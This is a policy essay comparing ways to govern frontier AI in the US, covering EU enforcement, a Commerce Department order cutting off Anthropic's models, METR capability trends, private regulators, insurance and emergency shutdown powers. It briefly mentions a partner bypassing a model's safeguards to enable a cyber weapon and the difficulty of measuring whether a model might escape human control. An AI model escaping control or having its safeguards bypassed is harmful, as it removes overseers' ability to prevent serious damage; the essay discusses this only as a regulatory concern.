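The Trump administration has tried to discourage the EU from enforcing its digital laws against American companies. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs over such rules. That December the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the EU's law on online content.

Despite the pressure, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion and X €120 million under other laws in the last four months of 2025. The pressure may have helped delay the AI Act's high-risk rules, but so may the missing standards and requests from dozens of European companies for a two-year pause.

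The AI Act is more exposed to this pressure than the privacy law. Individuals can sue under the privacy law, and each country has its own regulator. Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so a trade deal or a threat has to influence only one institution. The TikTok law was vulnerable in the same way because it also had a single enforcer.

### The five tests applied to foreign law

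The EU was slow. It gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models more than five years after the first proposal. But those rules are now in force, while Congress has not passed its own.

The act covers American developers that offer models in Europe, but it applies much less to a model that a company sells only in the United States or uses only internally. As with another state's law, Americans may benefit from the rules but can't enforce them or vote for the legislators who write them. Congress can't preempt a European law as it can a state law.

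European fines are large enough to matter to the biggest companies, though the Commission had barely begun to use its powers over AI by December 2026. Although an American president can't repeal the AI Act, European legislators can weaken it and the Commission can choose not to enforce it.

The rules for general-purpose models are fairly easy to update. The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the member governments object. It can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could only raise the threshold.

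## Pathways for governing AI

Each substitute does part of the work of a federal statute. The table compares them with a statute on the five tests.

| | Speed | Reach | Force | Durability | Technical fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | 50 days to never | National market | Whatever Congress chooses | High, unless a simple majority can repeal it | Poor, unless it delegates |
| Agency rule under an old law | Years | Often a whole industry | Legal penalties | Depends on courts and elections | Limited by old definitions |
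| Presidential action | Days to months | Exporters, contractors, grant recipients | From none to criminal penalties | Until a president changes course | Easy to revise |
| Lawsuits | Usually years after the harm | The parties | Up to billions of dollars | High for settlements | Flexible but unpredictable |
| State law | Often one to three years | One state, in practice often all for AI models | Fines of $1–3 million under frontier AI laws | The state or Congress can undo it | Fairly easy to amend |
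| Private standards | Weeks to years | Companies that join | Usually only reputation | While it suits the members | Very good |
| EU law | Over five years to enforcement | Models offered in Europe | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue | Safe from Congress, exposed to trade pressure | Thresholds can change without a new law |

Some of these pathways make up for one another's weaknesses. Companies can update their safety frameworks quickly but can also ignore them, so California requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but no American authority has clear legal power to stop a dangerous model before it does harm.

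### Stopping a model without a law

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable and Mythos. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, reports that the order in effect shut the models down worldwide because Anthropic couldn't check nationality on that scale. The department relied on export controls, but whether using a model over the internet counts as an export is unsettled. The government said a partner had bypassed a model's safeguards in a way that enabled a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow, already known to regulators and present in competitors' models. No independent standard existed for deciding who was right.

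*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) concluded in May that the administration lacked authority to require vetting of frontier models. The order Trump signed in June shortened the proposed pre-release review from 90 days to 30 and added a clause saying it imposed no mandate, Just Security reported. But after the Anthropic shutdown, OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model. By July, both companies had received the government's approval before a wide release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), though the White House denied approving or disapproving OpenAI's decision.

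*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, warns that a president could use this power to favor one company or party over another. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, raises a similar worry in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, arguing that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the administration hasn't published the framework it now uses, so outsiders don't know which models it covers.

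The power also has gaps. It depends on foreigners having access, so it is poorly suited to models that developers use only internally. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that no order can recall a model whose weights are public, because its developer no longer controls it. The federal framework leaves open models alone once companies have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

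### How far AI moves while a bill waits

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, a delay of D months would multiply the time horizon by:

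2^(D / 3.6)

| Delay | Comparable case | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | TikTok law, from bill to signature | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 15 months | California, from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53 in force | 4.2 | 18 times |
| 24 months | One full Congress | 6.7 | About 100 times |
| 40 months | EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 11.1 | About 2,200 times |

Public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A hundredfold increase would take them to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

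The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how METR's analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. Even so, a 10 percent error in either direction would put growth over two years anywhere from about 67-fold to 170-fold. The time horizons themselves are less certain, and could be 2.3 times too high or too low if there are systematic errors in the human times.

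Difficulty and danger do not rise in proportion to task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI progressed from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks also mostly involve software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and cautioned that the faster progress may not extend to other areas.

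The pace of AI progress matters most for rules that depend on what a model can do, such as a list of required tests or an exemption for models thought to be weak. If Congress wrote a test in early 2027 that only the best models could pass, ordinary ones might pass it before the law took effect. Many other rules don't depend on capability. A ban on publishing fake intimate images, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents will make as much sense in two years as they do now, though officials may receive many more reports.

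### One national law or a federal floor

Supporters of a national law with preemption want strong federal duties in exchange for a single set of rules. Writing the day after the midterms, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, was optimistic and expected a law stricter than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027. It would have narrower preemption and require testing and approval of the most powerful models. If Democrats won 56 Senate seats, as seemed possible that day, they would need only four Republican votes to end a filibuster.

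Overriding a veto would be much harder. Even at the top of Hashim's range, with 56 senators and 261 representatives, Democrats would need votes from 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) therefore sees an opening for a light-touch law that Trump would sign.

The refrigerant law of 2020 is an encouraging precedent, because industry wanted predictable rules and accepted federal limits in return for some preemption. The privacy bills are a discouraging precedent, and AI bills have met the same obstacle. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. If an AI bill did pass, its most likely flaw would be to cancel state rules before federal ones applied, as happened after Vermont's labeling law.

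A federal floor avoids that flaw and would also protect people in states that have no AI law. Federal health privacy rules have set such a floor since 2003. But a floor gives companies little relief from differing state laws, so they have less reason to support it. It would still need Republican votes in the Senate. A weak floor might change very little, since frontier developers already follow the state laws.

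### Must-pass bills and pressure from the states

Congress has often regulated technology by attaching narrow measures to larger bills, as with children's privacy and TikTok. The best argument for this route is that the parties don't have to settle preemption. Money for testing could be added this way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, has a budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan, as Axios reported. A spending bill could close that gap without giving the center any new power over companies. But congressional leaders would probably drop a binding duty to test models if it threatened the larger bill.

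States can also make Congress act by passing laws that companies dislike more than a federal compromise. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and even a moral duty to protect people. The food labels worked as leverage because manufacturers faced a deadline and an expensive choice. The frontier AI laws are milder and similar to one another, so a company can comply with all of them cheaply. Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Anthropic has even argued for reading federal preemption narrowly. A state would probably have to require something costlier, such as approval before release, to get the industry to negotiate. Governors in California and New York have so far removed provisions of that kind, and any federal bargain would probably be weaker than the state law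 that prompted it.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later cofounded Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the result it wants, such as a limit on the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It would license private regulators, and every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would design the tests, inspect their clients and compete to do this cheaply and well. The government would check the results and revoke the license of any regulator that fell short.

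The proposal's main attraction is that a private regulator can pay for experts the government can't attract and can change its tests without new legislation. Unlike the voluntary reviewers who work with Anthropic today, it would also hold a license that it could lose. A statute could guarantee the regulator access and require that the government receive the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study.

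Credit rating agencies show how such a system can fail. Financial rules relied on their ratings, but the companies selling securities chose and paid the agency that rated them. Before the 2008 crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. AI developers would have the same choice under the FRONTIER Act.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied private auditors who measured factories' pollution. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. But inspectors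 could repeat a pollution reading with the same instrument, while there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model might escape human control. Hadfield and Clark's system also assumes that the government can tell whether the private regulators are succeeding, which is especially hard for disasters that haven't happened yet.

### Compulsory insurance

Liability alone gives a developer too little reason to prevent a disaster it couldn't pay for. Compulsory insurance could help, if insurers charged more for riskier models. If the developer has wealth W and insurance I, and a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a disaster costing H by r, the most the developer would pay for the safeguard each year becomes:

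r × min(H, W + I)

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, a possible disaster would cost $10 trillion, and a $20 billion safeguard would cut the yearly risk by half a percentage point. The safeguard pays for itself only if the developer's worth and insurance total at least $4 trillion, so the developer would need $3 trillion of insurance. The comparable pool for American nuclear reactors is about $16 billion.

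Insurance is more promising for medium-sized accidents, such as an AI agent that disables a hospital's computers. Insurers could learn from claims and refuse to cover developers with poor security, much as fire insurers once demanded safer wiring. States regulate most insurance, so a state could require coverage before Congress does. The likely failure is that a law would require too little coverage and also cap liability, leaving victims to bear most of the cost of a catastrophe.

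### A law ready for a crisis

In the fall of 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose maker had used a poisonous solvent and hadn't tested the medicine for safety. The 1906 drug law didn't require such tests, and the government could seize the product only because the word "elixir" wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Congress had been considering a stronger law since 1933 and passed one by June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The new law required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it.

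Supporters of crisis-ready legislation want to do the same for AI by negotiating the text, definitions and enforcement agency in advance. Writing a law after a crisis begins can be slow. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, when unemployment had already peaked. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would grow about fivefold in eight months and about 70-fold in 22 months.

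Speed can also produce a bad law. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and it included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. The people with a draft ready have the most influence after a disaster, whether or not their draft fits what went wrong. Parties may disagree about whom to blame, and the AI incidents of summer 2026 weren't enough to produce a law. The plan accepts that a disaster will come first, so it is a poor defense against an irreversible one.

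### The case for restraint

Some people think Congress should do little even if it can agree. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes supporters' argument that light regulation in the 1990s made modern electronic commerce possible. Critics reply that the same policy contributed to social media's harm to mental health and democracy. The economics of regulation also provides reasons for restraint, since large companies often influence the rules that govern them and early rules can lock mistaken assumptions into law.

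Encryption policy in the 1990s supports the case for restraint. To protect national security, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, so software companies built deliberately weak versions for foreign customers. The government relaxed the restrictions in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak encryption, which left Americans as well as foreigners less secure. Colorado's legislature replaced its first AI law before the law took effect, which also suggests that early rules can be hard to get right.

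But Congress also passed Section 230 and the copyright act, which protected websites from lawsuits that might have ruined them. Anupam Chander, the legal scholar Carvão and colleagues cite for the argument, credits those laws with helping Silicon Valley succeed. The United States also had more venture capital and a larger single market than its competitors, so it is hard to tell how much light regulation contributed. Some of the costs came later, such as Meta's settlements and judgments in 2026 over products that had been on the market for years.

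The comparison between the internet and AI is weakest for catastrophic risk. A country can fix a bad privacy policy after the harm appears, but it may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous model. The internet's record is therefore a better argument against detailed rules for ordinary uses of AI than against testing the most capable models. Gridlock also does not guarantee government restraint. Even without a statute, the government stopped Anthropic's models, and companies had less warning and fewer protections than a law could have given them.

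### How long laws last

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured how long policy choices persist by comparing state referendums that barely passed with ones that barely failed. The data cover more than 800 policies since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Chance largely determines the winner of such close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. Freitas-Groff's best explanation is that people stop paying attention after the vote, so neither side returns to change the result.

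The smaller samples of legislation show a similar pattern, but proposals that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. Policies that attracted more news coverage were also less likely to last, and AI attracts a great deal of coverage. The results are therefore only a rough guide to a federal AI law, but they suggest that both missed opportunities and mistakes can matter for decades. A preemption clause with no expiry date might outlast the federal duties that justified it.

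Freitas-Groff also recorded only whether a policy was in force, not how well it worked. A computing threshold could stay in the law for 50 years but stop covering dangerous models after three.

### Designs that resist decay

The simplest protection is to let an agency adjust the thresholds, as the European Commission can. Courts are likely to accept this if Congress expressly delegates the decision to the agency, which *Loper Bright* still allows. In 2025 the Supreme Court also rejected, 6 to 3, a claim that Congress had delegated too much power over telephone subsidies. The Court allowed a private body to help run that program because the FCC kept the final say, so licensed AI regulators would be legally safest if an agency could overrule them.

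Congress could also define frontier models by comparison with the best ones available, as the Center for American Progress does. That definition would stay current as models improve, but a model dangerous enough to regulate in 2027 would no longer be covered once better ones appeared, even though it would be no safer. A law can avoid this by keeping a model covered until the agency finds that it no longer poses a serious risk.

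A duty to update the rules is legally safe but easy to neglect. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave several agencies tasks to finish by March 11, and only the Justice Department met the deadline, according to Jung. Congress used a stronger method in its 1984 amendments to the hazardous waste law, which would automatically ban putting the waste in landfills if EPA missed its deadlines for treatment standards. This gave industry a reason to want the standards on time, and EPA finished the last group as the deadline arrived in May 1990. An AI law could likewise lower its computing threshold every year unless the agency decided otherwise.

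Sunset dates force Congress to revisit a law, but Congress may then fail to renew it. Federal security rules for high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023 after a single senator blocked a quick extension that the House had passed 409 to 1. A safer design makes the safety duties permanent and puts the sunset on the preemption of state laws. If Congress failed to renew preemption, states would regain their powers and companies would have a reason to ask for a new law.

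Emergency powers face the greatest legal risk. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers have not made clear who decides, what the order shuts off and when it is justified. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary and subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

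The override would be hard to use because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress would have more control if each order expired after a few weeks unless a new law extended it, but gridlock could then let an order lapse while the danger remained.

The First Amendment is another obstacle. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) goes further and treats restrictions on releasing open models as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts rarely allow. An emergency order would be more likely to survive in court if the government had to go before a judge within days and prove the danger,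 as the Supreme Court required of film censors in 1965.
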